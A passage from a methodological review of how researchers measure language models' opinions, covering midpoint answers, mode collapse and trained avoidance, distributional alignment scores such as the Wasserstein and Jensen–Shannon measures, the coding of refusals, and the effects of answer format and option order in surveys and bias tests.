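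Khan and colleagues conclude that the format largely creates such preferences. That may be right, but a small, steady lean would produce the same two results. They presented each pair of countries in both orders, so a simple habit of picking the first option should have cancelled out. The results don't rule out a slight lean or a more complicated effect of the format, but they give little support to a strong lean.

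Noise as low as in the example is plausible. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, all at a temperature of 1. Ratings gave each model's stance on a dilemma, θ, from −1 to 1. Huang then fitted the yes-or-no answers with the formula

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

where m is the push that comes from the form of the question and s is how gradually the answer switches as the stance changes. A small s means that the model gives a firm answer even when its stance is slight. The values of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95, a difference of about thirty times. They aren't directly comparable with σ, but they show that models differ greatly in steadiness even when the temperature is the same.

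Huang also found almost no measured bias from the form of the question in several configurations, but this result could mean three different things. For GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, the low figure was genuine, because the model was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and the form still barely affected its answers. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its firm stances on the others hid two large effects in opposite directions. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched so sharply between answers that the data could not show whether its low figure was genuine. A variance of zero is similarly ambiguous, because the model may be unaffected or the question may have given it no room to show an effect.

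### When the tendency depends on the wording

So far we have treated μ as fixed for a given model, but if the model has no stable attitude, μ changes with the prompt. Suppose μ averages 0 across wordings with a standard deviation of 1, while the noise between runs of the same wording is only 0.05. Then about 38 percent of wordings will produce the midpoint on almost every run, and most of the rest will produce some other answer just as consistently.

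Research on choices suggests that real models fall between this case and a single fixed tendency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that random noise around one ranking could not explain models' inconsistent choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, for any combination of model and dataset tested. Buchanan and Foster found almost perfectly consistent rankings when models chose between investments, although irrelevant changes to the menu altered the strength of the preferences. Investments described by a return and a risk are much easier to rank than most subjects, so this result may not carry over to political opinions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found that models' answers to political questions changed with slight paraphrases and with how the prompt forced them to choose.

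### What each explanation predicts

A researcher can't identify the cause from the answers to one question, so they have to change something and see what happens. The table lists what each explanation predicts for a model that always gives the midpoint on a contested question. The mode collapse column assumes that the model had at least a slight preference for the midpoint before its answers narrowed.

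| Change | Genuine neutrality | Trained avoidance | Mode collapse | No stable attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless subject | Takes a side wherever it has a preference | Gives opinions more freely | One fixed answer, often not the midpoint | Fixed answers that differ between wordings |
| Base model | Balanced answers, unless training removed a lean | Midpoint much less common | Midpoint already the favourite, but with more variety | Answers differ between wordings here too |
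| Midpoint removed | Even split between the sides | Refusal, or one side if there is a lean | One side almost every time, even from a tiny lean | Side depends on the wording |
| Statement reversed | Midpoint again | Midpoint again | Midpoint again | Often a different answer |
| Finer scale | Exact middle, or evenly around it | Exact middle | One fixed number, perhaps off-centre | Number depends on the wording |
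| Permission to give an opinion | Still no side | May take a side | Little change | Depends on how the permission is worded |

These tendencies have exceptions. A neutral model whose answers have also collapsed might not split evenly without a midpoint, because it could always pick whichever option comes first. A model trained to disclaim all preferences may also avoid taking sides on harmless subjects.

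A request for a random number can serve as a control on a harmless subject. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probabilities that open models assign to each number instead of sampling their answers. When asked for a number from 1 to 5, tuned models favoured 3 in 30 of 33 test conditions and almost never gave 1 or 5. A model that also answers 3 when there is nothing to avoid may simply favour that number.

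A new favourite answer to an opinion question after tuning is stronger evidence of avoidance if the base model clearly favoured something else. Simple narrowing makes the most likely answer more likely without replacing it, but when the base model has only a slight preference, a small shift in probabilities could change the favourite. In Ansari's results for numbers from 1 to 30, all 15 tuned models varied less than their base models, and 12 also had a new favourite number. Many of those base models had only slight preferences.

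The effect of removing the midpoint varies with the subject. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that a neutral option rarely shifted the measured preference by more than five percentage points, a much smaller effect than in GPT-4o's answers about nationality. A forced choice also merges weak preference, indifference and uncertainty into one answer. *Mind the Gap* therefore offered "Equal Preference" and "Depends" as separate options, although a model trained to avoid taking sides could use either to do so.

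Reversing the statement reveals little while the midpoint is available, since three of the four explanations predict the same answer. Reversal is much more useful when the model has to choose a side. A model with a real leaning should agree with "taxes should rise" and disagree with "taxes should not rise", while a model with a habit of agreeing will agree with both. Even a pass on this test can mislead. GPT-5.6 Luna, run without reasoning, passed Huang's standard reversal test, yet a fuller design with neutral labels showed a strong bias towards whichever verdict was affirmative.

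A finer scale is an easy way to expose a mild lean, provided the model uses the scale sensibly. With nine options covering the same range as the original five, the midpoint covers only values from −0.25 to 0.25. The model with a lean of 0.4 and noise of 0.05 would then choose the option just above the middle 99.9 percent of the time. In pilot tests for *Measuring the Machine* (2026), however, models' answers on ten-point scales became noisy, flat or stuck at the extremes. Those were older models, but a tendency to pick a particular number could cause similar trouble today.

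In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) asked models about experiences such as distress, first as themselves and then as a typical person, to separate a trained restriction from a missing ability. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models least willing to claim such experiences endorsed the statements at 0.19 as themselves and 0.47 as a typical person. Among the most willing models, endorsement rose only from 0.54 to 0.58. For political opinions, the same comparison can show that a model is able to give one-sided answers, but an opinion it gives while playing somebody else may not be its own lean.

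### Which comparisons separate the explanations best

The best way to tell avoidance from mode collapse is to change the subject and the training stage together. Both explanations predict that the midpoint becomes more common after post-training, but only avoidance predicts a larger rise on contested subjects. If M is the share of answers at the midpoint, the quantity of interest is

D = (M_tuned − M_base) on contested questions − (M_tuned − M_base) on harmless questions

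If the share of midpoint answers rises from 10 to 94 percent on questions about abortion but stays at 10 percent on harmless questions with a similar starting distribution, D is 84 percentage points, which is strong evidence of avoidance. If the share rises from 40 to 94 percent on both, D is zero and mode collapse is the better explanation. The starting distributions must be similar because narrowing alone affects moderate and polarised models differently.

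*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind with open-ended text. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B completed a sentence about abortion access by calling it a right, and one about Medicare for All by calling it a disaster. The tuned version described several perspectives or gave a neutral account. The two versions gave similar advice on the best way to cook a steak. This contrast suggests avoidance rather than a general loss of variety, though a single harmless prompt is a weak control.

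This comparison can't show whether the model has a lean. The most informative test for that removes the midpoint, reverses the statement and balances the order of the options. Low noise can let a midpoint hide a lean, but it also makes a two-option question very sensitive to a lean. If a model splits evenly over fifty forced choices, the result is compatible with a lean of up to about 0.36 when σ is 1, but only about 0.02 when σ is 0.05.

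Several comparisons are necessary because each leaves at least two explanations possible. If a model always picks the same side in a forced choice, avoidance could have been hiding a strong lean, or mode collapse could have exaggerated a trivial one. A finer scale helps to tell these apart if the model uses it sensibly, and rewording the question can show whether the lean is stable. Outsiders lack base versions of the leading commercial models, so they have to rely more on harmless subjects and changes to the question.

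## How do measures of agreement with public opinion score a fixed middle answer?

Much of the research on models' opinions measures distributional alignment, which is how closely a model's answers match the results of a real survey, rather than whether the model leans to one side. A model that gives the same answer every time cannot match a population whose members disagree, but it can still score fairly well if that answer is the midpoint. The way researchers record refusals can also make a model look neutral when it did not answer.

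### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the score that many later studies use. The study compared nine models with the American public and with 60 demographic groups on OpinionQA, a new dataset of 1,498 questions from 15 Pew polls. It used the probability that each model gave to each answer instead of asking each question many times.

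Total variation distance doesn't take the order of the answers into account. Suppose that everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". Both models get a distance of 1, the worst possible value, because neither ever gives the same answer as the public, even though "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is.

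Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. For ordered answers, *ChronoCulture* (2026) gives a simple formula. When the options are one step apart, it becomes

W = Σ |F(j) − G(j)|, summed over every option j except the last

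where F(j) is the share of people who chose option j or a lower one, and G(j) is the same share for the model. Santurkar and colleagues convert this into a score for each question and average it over all questions:

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of options, so N − 1 is the distance between the ends of the scale. A score of 1 is a perfect match. In the four-option example, the model that answers "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and the one that answers "not at all" scores 0. Some studies, such as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), report the distance instead of the score, so a higher number means worse agreement.

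For answers without a natural order, such as a choice of political party, Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, it is

JS = √{[KL(P, M) + KL(Q, M)] / 2}

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms to base 2, the distance runs from 0 to 1. It also remains finite for a model that always gives the same answer. The KL divergence of the human answers from the model's would be infinite in that case, because people give answers that the model never gives.

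Some researchers use measures of this kind for ordered questions too. A 2026 study of Asian public opinion by Shankar and colleagues relies mainly on Jensen–Shannon divergence and a similar measure, Hellinger distance. Neither measure accounts for how far apart the answers are on the scale. The study is also called *Mind the Gap* but is unrelated to the study of stated preferences mentioned earlier.

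### A polarised public and a model that always answers 3

Suppose 35 percent of the public strongly disagree with a statement, 35 percent strongly agree, and 10 percent choose each of the three answers in between. The table shows how four invented models score against this public. Higher is better for the Santurkar score, and lower is better for the two distances.

| Model's answers | Santurkar score | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance |
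|---|---|---|---|
| 3 every time | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 1 every time | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% on answers 1 to 5 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 20% on each answer | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

For the model that always answers 3, the cumulative shares differ from the public's by 0.35, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.35. These add up to 1.6, so its Santurkar score is 1 − 1.6/4 = 0.60. For the model that always answers 1, the differences add up to 2.0, which gives a lower score of 0.50. Total variation reverses this order because only 10 percent of people chose 3, while 35 percent chose 1.

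The reversal occurs because the best fixed answer depends on the measure. When the model always gives the same answer, the Wasserstein distance is the average number of steps between people's answers and the model's, which is smallest when the model gives the public's median answer. Total variation is the share of people who gave a different answer from the model, so it is smallest when the model gives the most popular answer. In a polarised population, the median can be an answer that hardly anyone holds.

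A fixed midpoint is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer, so its Santurkar score cannot fall below 0.50, whereas a fixed answer at one end can score anything from 0 to 1. If the public is moderate, with 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent on the five answers, the fixed midpoint scores 0.80. That is higher than on the polarised question, even though the model gives the same answer to both.

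The model in the third row leans towards agreement, with an average answer of 3.5. It still scores better on all three measures than the model that always answers 3, because its answers are spread over the scale. An alignment score is therefore not evidence of whether a model is neutral or leans to one side. The fourth model does better than the third on two of the measures and ties with it on total variation, although it could produce its answers by choosing among the five options at random.

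Random-looking answers may have raised some of the scores that Santurkar and colleagues reported. Of their nine models, ada agreed best with political moderates, scoring 0.82. It was a base model with 350 million parameters, the smallest in the study. The much larger base model davinci scored 0.79, and the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.71. Ada is unlikely to have captured American opinion best. A weak model tends to spread its probability over the options, which tends to raise this score.

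Text-davinci-003 typically gave one option more than 99 percent of the probability. Santurkar and colleagues compared its answers with a sharpened version of each political group's answers, in which almost all the weight lay on the most common one. The model's answers resembled the sharpened answers of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Comparing only the most common answers would have made the model appear to represent Democrats very well.

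Fixed answers also make a model look worst on contested subjects. In *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 498 contentious questions as a member of various demographic groups. The model's answers were further from the human answers when the human answers varied more. Hong and colleagues suggest that the model may be hard to steer or may have safeguards on controversial topics. But some of the pattern could be arithmetic. The best fixed answer is the public's median, and people's average distance from their median usually grows as they disagree more, so a model that collapsed equally on every subject would produce the same trend.

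The same study argues that a middling distance can't be called large or small without a baseline, and proposes a statistical test instead. The test pools the human and model answers, shuffles them between the two groups many times, and checks how often chance produces a gap as big as the real one. For every demographic group, it found a significant difference on at least three-quarters of the questions. This shows that a gap exists but not how big it is, because with enough answers the test will detect even a trivial one.

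### Why describing opinions works better than sampling them

A model's score also depends on how researchers obtain its distribution. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three methods:

- **Token probabilities.** They read off the probability of each answer, as Santurkar and colleagues had done.
- **A sequence of answers.** They asked the model to write out 30 answers in a row, as if it were drawing them from the group.
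- **A stated distribution.** They asked the model to write down the percentages, such as 25 percent for A and 20 percent for B.

The first test of the methods used a biased coin, with the probability of heads given in the prompt. The token probabilities for "heads" and "tails" were far from the requested ones, but the written sequences and stated percentages were much closer.

The full benchmark uses three sets of questions. The first has 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, and the second has 100 questions on which countries disagree, taken from a collection of international surveys. The third tests opinions that are not openly political, using 346 people's ratings of how likely they were to read books from a list of 235. The models had to reproduce the answers of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country. Some prompts only named the group, while others also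 gave its real answers to five similar questions.

The table gives the average total variation distance, so lower is better. The last column shows the temperature-adjusted token probabilities.

| Model | Stated distribution | 30 answers | Token probabilities | Adjusted token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
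| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

The unadjusted token probabilities scored worse than giving every option the same probability, which would have scored 0.363. Every stated distribution did better. In later tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o also did better when it described the distribution than when its token probabilities were used.

Narrowing explains much of this difference. It removes the spread of answers when a tuned model has to pick one, but not when the model states percentages, because its most likely reply then describes a spread. Adjusting the temperature halved GPT-4's distance, which suggests that overconfidence was its main problem, but it hardly helped Llama.

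Meister and colleagues use the term "knowledge-to-simulation gap" for how much worse a model does when it samples answers than when it states the distribution. To calculate it, they divide the distance for the 30 sampled answers by the distance for the stated distribution and subtract 1. The gap ranged from 9 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44 percent for Claude Opus, even though Claude Opus described the distributions best. Part of every gap is unavoidable, because 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would still be 0.115 away from it by chance.

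The benchmark also includes a fixed-answer baseline, in which a model always gives the group's most popular answer. Its reported distance is 0.71, which is probably too high because it would mean that the most popular answer averaged only 29 percent support. With support that low on a four-option question, such as those about books, an even spread would be at most about 0.11 from the group's true distribution of answers, far below the 0.363 reported for it. If the calculation left out the factor of one half in total variation, the correct figure for the fixed-answer baseline would be about 0.36, roughly the same as for the even spread.

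People who tried the same task on the American questions and the books had an average distance of 0.250. GPT-4's stated distributions were slightly closer, at 0.204. Meister and colleagues do not find this very encouraging, because people are known to be poor judges of what the other political side thinks. Naming a group also led to stereotyped answers. When models played Democrats, 13 percent of their answers about reading a book were "very unlikely", compared with 33 percent for real Democrats. Examples of real answers reduced this error.

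### Higher scores in newer studies

Later studies have often used stated distributions, and their scores are higher. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) took 144 questions from the World Values Survey, whose latest wave covers 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average Santurkar score, 0.862. For China, its score rose from 0.835 to 0.904 when the researchers wrote the prompt in Chinese, told it to answer as a Chinese person and included real Chinese answers to other questions.

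These scores do not show that GPT-5's own answers vary, because a model can describe disagreement accurately and still always give the same answer. Santurkar and colleagues' method would detect that fixed answer, but asking a model to state a distribution can miss it completely. The difference between GPT-5's 0.862 and text-davinci-003's 0.71 is therefore weak evidence that models have become less collapsed.

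*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) estimates how much of a model's distance from public opinion comes from excessive certainty, using token probabilities from a small Llama 3.2 model on OpinionQA. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22. Using one temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17. Using the best temperature for each question, which requires knowing the human answers in advance, reduced it to 0.11. Temperature changes the spread of the model's probabilities but not the ranking of its answers, so about half of the distance remained even after the best possible correction of spread.

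Jo then trained the model on the human distributions. On questions it had not seen, the distance was 0.13, so training can restore much of the missing variety. However, the trained model may reproduce the public's disagreement on questions where it previously had a fixed answer, and we could then infer nothing about its original view from a good score.

### How coding creates or hides neutrality

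Researchers have to decide how to treat refusals before they can calculate any of these measures. Suppose a model is asked a question 100 times and refuses 80 times, answers "agree" 15 times and chooses the midpoint 5 times.

| Treatment of the 80 refusals | Midpoint | Agree | Refused | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 25% | 75% | – | 3.75 |
| Recorded as 3 | 85% | 15% | – | 3.15 |
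| Kept as a separate outcome | 5% | 15% | 80% | 3.75 when it answered |

Dropping the refusals makes the model look opinionated, while recording them as 3 makes it look almost perfectly neutral. Against the polarised public in the earlier example, both versions happen to get the same Santurkar score (0.64) and the same total variation distance (0.80), so neither measure shows that the researcher's choice changed the model's apparent behaviour.

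Santurkar and colleagues dropped refusals and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one, because a refusal has no place on an ordered scale. They reported refusal rates separately. OpenAI's three tuned davinci models gave the refusal option only about 2 to 4 percent of the probability, so dropping it changed little. The four base models gave it between 13 and 21 percent, probably more because they tend to spread probability over every option than because they avoid answering.

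The same procedure would be much riskier with current systems. In the September 2026 audit, Gemma never took a position on abortion and Claude rarely did. A score based on the remaining answers would leave out Gemma and cover only the few times Claude gave an opinion.

Santurkar and colleagues also had to assign values to answers such as "neither" or "about the same", which Pew often lists last. They used the average of the other options, so if "very good" is 1 and "very bad" is 2, "neither good nor bad" is 1.5. This is sensible for a person with a moderate view, but it also protects a model that uses "neither" to avoid the question from a low score, just as a fixed midpoint would. Wachter and colleagues cite 2005 research by Johns, which found that a middle category improves questions on which many people really are neutral but makes questions on polarising topics less valid.

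Filling in missing answers can create neutral answers that the questionnaire did not allow. In a study of Swiss politics, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) replaced unreadable replies with 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 that had no neutral option. The main result held when other values were used instead of 50. The analysis also excluded models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, which protects the estimate but removes the models that avoid politics most.

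Researchers can also exclude questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) leaves out of its main analysis any question that at least one model refused completely. One of these asked people to place themselves on the left–right scale, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. Human respondents also declined these two most often, at 14.9 and 13.2 percent. Excluding such questions makes the models easier to compare, but it leaves the questions on which avoidance is least likely to show.

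Counting refusals separately avoids these problems. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which examines how models write about Swedish political issues, sorts each text into one of five positions, including "neutral/ambivalent", or into a sixth category for refusals. Only 0.9 percent of 146,350 texts were refusals. Because refusals have their own category, readers can tell that the neutral texts in this study were not refusals. Timoneda also separated refusals from positions in the September audit.

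### What to report beside the average score

A study should report how often the model refused, how often it chose the midpoint, and how the researchers handled unusable answers. If they filled in or dropped any, they should repeat the calculation with those answers handled differently.

The score needs to be compared with baselines from the same questions. The most useful baseline is the score of a model that always gives the midpoint, followed by the scores of a model that always gives the best fixed answer and one that spreads its answers evenly across the options. Human comparisons also help. Santurkar and colleagues found that all 60 demographic groups matched the American public better than any of their models did. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-R1's scores looked high, but it matched most countries less well than the average of all countries' answers did.

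Studies should report differences in centre and spread separately, as *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) recommends. In the polarised example, the model that always answers 3 matches the public's average exactly but has no spread. The leaning model's average is half a point too high, but its standard deviation is 76 percent of the public's. An average score of 0.60 or 0.85 does not show how far a model differs from the public in centre or in spread.

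Researchers should also say how they obtained the distribution and preferably use more than one method, as *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) does. If the percentages a model states differ greatly from the distribution of its repeated answers, that would show that the model can describe a disagreement it does not reproduce. Sampling error depends on both the number of runs and the number of people surveyed. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* warns that a group of 15 survey respondents gives a less stable distribution than one of 350.

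A model can score well on individual questions without reproducing the relationships between people's answers to different questions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) had a small model, Phi-3, answer 193 World Values Survey questions on behalf of ten groups, 500 times per question. It compared simple role-play instructions with versions of the model fine-tuned on text by members of each group. The fine-tuned versions came closer to the human answers on individual questions. Role-play more often collapsed onto a single answer, but it reproduced the relationships between questions slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16 against 0.09, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. A model that gives the midpoint for every group on every question would have no such relationships to compare, however well it scored on each question.

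## What happens when the middle option is removed or the question is put another way?

A model that has a preference but has learned not to state it should lean the same way when the question changes, while the answers of a model with no settled preference should vary with the wording, the format or the person asking. Published tests have found both patterns, sometimes in the same model.

### Taking the middle option away

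The Political Compass Test, an online quiz, asks people to react to 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Most researchers who gave it to language models in 2023 told the model it had to pick an answer. In early 2024, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* gave the test to ten models without that instruction. Five produced at most one usable answer each, and the model that answered most often, a version of Mistral 7B, still gave no usable answer for about a quarter of the statements.

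The researchers read 100 of the unusable replies. In 95, the model said it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it argued for both sides. Only 6 were outright refusals. This looks like trained avoidance, and pressure overcame it in only some models. When the prompt insisted on a choice, the GPT-3.5 models gave usable answers at least 80 percent of the time, while the GPT-4 models gave few or none. The Llama 2 models gave usable answers when plainly instructed to choose, but stopped doing so when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. A forced-choice score therefore describes only the models that give usable answers under pressure.

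The answers also depended on small changes in wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Across ten such wordings, its answers switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did so on 14. The temperature was zero, so the wording caused these changes. Both models still landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart with every wording. This pattern is more likely to come from a weak general lean than from a settled view on each statement.

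The Political Compass has no middle option to remove. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) deleted the middle option from 126 American survey questions. In a question about the size of the country's military, for example, they removed "kept about as is". They drew 50 answers to each version of a question at a temperature of 1. When people lose the middle option, they usually move to the mild answers on either side of it. All but one of the preference-tuned models shifted this way more strongly than the Llama 2 base models did.

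That suggests the tuned models had been using the midpoint in place of a mild answer. It doesn't show that they lean to one side, because the measure combines mild answers from both sides and would be the same if a model split evenly between them. Some of the shift may also come from a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt. Misspelled words hardly affect people's survey answers, but they affected every model in the study. The tuned version of a Llama 2 model usually reacted more than the base model when both reacted.

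Tam makes a broader objection to forced choice. The tuned Llama model in that study gave balanced replies to all 84 prompts, which a questionnaire without a neutral option would not allow. The left-wing lean that other studies report may therefore be only the model's default when it cannot give a balanced reply. Tam is right to call this default an artefact if it appears only on questionnaires. But if it points the same way in every format, it is a consistent tendency and will affect users who demand a straight answer.

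### Adding a neutral option

The reverse experiment lets a model stay neutral where it would otherwise have to choose. *Mind the Gap*, the January 2026 study of stated preferences, did this with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. It measured stated preferences by asking each model which of two values mattered more, and revealed preferences by having the model choose between two actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas, where each action served different values. It then ranked the values both ways and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

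With forced choices on both sides, the match varied widely and was about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers then allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions, and the models gave them between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time. When they dropped the neutral answers and ranked the values using the rest, the match for Llama 3.1 405B rose to about 0.7.

Dropping the comparisons that the models answered neutrally improved the match, which suggests that the models tended to be neutral where their preference was weak and to choose where it was strong. If they had been avoiding comparisons at random, dropping those comparisons would have left fewer, noisier answers and should not have improved the match. This favours near-indifference over a blanket policy of avoidance, at least for the models that still made some choices. The method gives no information about a model that answered neutrally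 every time, because it left nothing to rank.

When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation between words and actions fell to around zero or below for many models. Some, including versions of Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model, hardly chose an action at all. The drop shows that much of the apparent order in the models' values came from the requirement to choose. It does not show that their words and actions conflict, because the few remaining choices were a poor basis for a ranking.

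A neutral option has a different effect when the choice is between people. *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, published in June 2026, put ten open models through five tests of social bias, with 25 answers per prompt. The prompts gave no good reason to prefer either option. The study measured the parity gap, which is the difference between how often a model picks each side, so an 80 to 20 split is a gap of 60 points. Each pair appeared in both orders, and some versions added a third option, "Prefer not to answer".

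The paper concludes that this option rarely moved the gap by more than five points, but its detailed results for gender are less uniform. The gap moved by at least five points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and test, mostly on two tests where the models declined to choose nearly every time. The table shows the gaps, in points, for two of the models on four of the tests. The last figure in each cell counts only the answers that still picked a side.

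| Test | Llama 3.1 70B: declined; gap without and with the option | Qwen 3.5 27B: declined; gap without and with the option |
|---|---|---|
| Which association is more unusual | 2%; 61 and 61 | 11%; 58 and 64 |
| Who fits an ambiguous description | 93%; 26 and 14 | 99%; 10 and 3 |
| Who should get an advantage | 92%; 77 and 33 | 98%; 10 and 4 |
| Who probably made a toxic remark | 24%; 95 and 97 | 84%; 45 and 63 |

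In the top row, the neutral option made little difference because the models seldom used it. In the next two rows, they used it almost every time and the gap shrank, so forced choice had produced much of the apparent preference. The bottom row has the clearest sign of a model avoiding a question while still leaning one way. Qwen 3.5 would have looked fair from a count of neutral answers, because it declined 84 percent of the time, but when it did answer, it attributed the toxic remark to a man even more often than under forced choice.

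The same study compared forced choices with separate questions about each person. For example, a school needs a maths teacher, and the model either chooses between Mary and James or says yes or no to each. On one of the stereotype tests, the gap was 51 to 82 points when the models had to compare, but only about 2 to 16 points when they judged each case alone. The researchers conclude that comparison brings out hidden prejudice, but a slight, consistent preference could produce the same result.

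Reasoning seems to make a model settle on one side more firmly. The default prompt told models to think step by step, and when the researchers asked for an immediate answer instead, GPT-OSS 120B's gap on that test fell from 77 points to zero. Zero does not prove neutrality here, because a model that always picks the first option also scores zero when the results from both orders are weighted equally. But across 54 versions of the prompt, the gaps varied less with reasoning than without it.

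Models can also lean toward one side while supposedly choosing at random. When explicitly asked for a random answer, Llama 3.1 70B still had a gap of 63 points on the same stereotype test, compared with 75 normally. Qwen 3.5 came much closer to a fair draw, as its gap fell from 71 points to 12.

### Changing the order and wording of the options

A model might choose an answer because of its position in the list. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They measured the probability each model assigned to each answer, then repeated the questions with the options reordered, so that the same answer might be labeled A in one version and B in another.

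Every model had a substantial bias for or against the letter A. The paper corrects for this by averaging over both answer orders, and gives the example of a question about whether a person has given birth in the past year. With "yes" listed as A, the model gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11, which makes "yes" 88 percent likely once the two are scaled to add up to one. With "no" listed as A, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.15, and "yes" drops to 16 percent. The average is 52 percent, although the model gave a confident answer each time.

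After this correction, base models of every size spread their answers almost evenly on every question. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, so the content had some influence on them, but they were still closer to an even spread than to the real census figures. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census figures than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

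For base models, this supports the view that survey answers don't reflect an attitude. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because census questions ask about facts such as a person's income or health insurance. A model has neither, so an even split is arguably a sensible reply. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related pattern in opinion surveys, where models seemed to agree most with whichever groups of people had the most evenly spread answers. This may explain why earlier work found base models closest to moderates and people on low incomes.

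An even spread after correction also doesn't mean that a model answers at random. A model that always picks A has zero variance for any one order of the options, and its answers spread evenly only when a researcher averages over the orders. The same problem could arise with a fixed midpoint. The midpoint of a five-point scale is the third option even when the scale is reversed, so reversing the scale can't reveal a habit of picking whatever is in the middle. The researcher would have to shuffle the options fully, which looks odd on an ordered scale but would move the neutral answer to other positions.

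Reversing the options reveals a preference for one end of the list. Williams and colleagues found that it moved the average answer of Phi-3, a small model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The model favoured later options. People show such effects too, but theirs are usually modest. To cancel the bias, the researchers reversed the options in half of the runs, a standard remedy that can itself create a neutral average. If a model always picks the last option, half of its answers are scored 5 and half are scored 1. The mean is then 3, and only the spread shows that the model wasn't choosing the middle option.

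Khan and colleagues also found that answers changed greatly when they reversed a scale to run from high to low, or changed the format in which the model had to reply. Newer work suggests that tuning makes models less sensitive to such changes. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models, in both base and tuned form, on 1,235 opinion questions. They wrote five reworded versions of each answer scale and tried six orders of the options and four ways of labelling them.

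The base models sometimes switched sides on a question when only the scale had changed. Tuning cut response variance by about half, and the tuned models largely treated scales with the same meaning as equivalent. When the options came in random order, the tuned models were more consistent if the options had no letters or numbers, probably because a label like "A" or "1" carries associations.

This is evidence against the idea that tuned models have no attitude and only react to the form of the question. But it can't rule out mode collapse or avoidance, because a model that picked the neutral answer on every version of every scale would also be perfectly consistent. Consistency across wordings is evidence of a lean only when the answers favor one side.

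### From rating scales to free text

Some format changes alter the task itself. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked three small models the same questions in multiple-choice, rating-scale and open-ended formats. In one item, a girl finds her maths class too easy and a boy is afraid of failing it. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" from a list. On a rating scale, it strongly disagreed that the boy is bad at maths, but in free text it answered "the boy".

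Mistral 7B had the strongest overall bias of the three models on multiple-choice questions and the weakest on open ones. All three were more likely to avoid a definite answer on open questions. The scoring did not separate refusals, vague answers and correct statements that the text doesn't give the answer, so the lower bias on open questions may reflect avoidance, caution or good reading.

The average bias on ambiguous questions was close to zero on the rating scales, but the models seldom used the midpoint. They often gave strong ratings in both directions, which cancelled out. These results favour the view that small models lack a settled attitude, but larger models may be steadier.

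### From questionnaires to real votes

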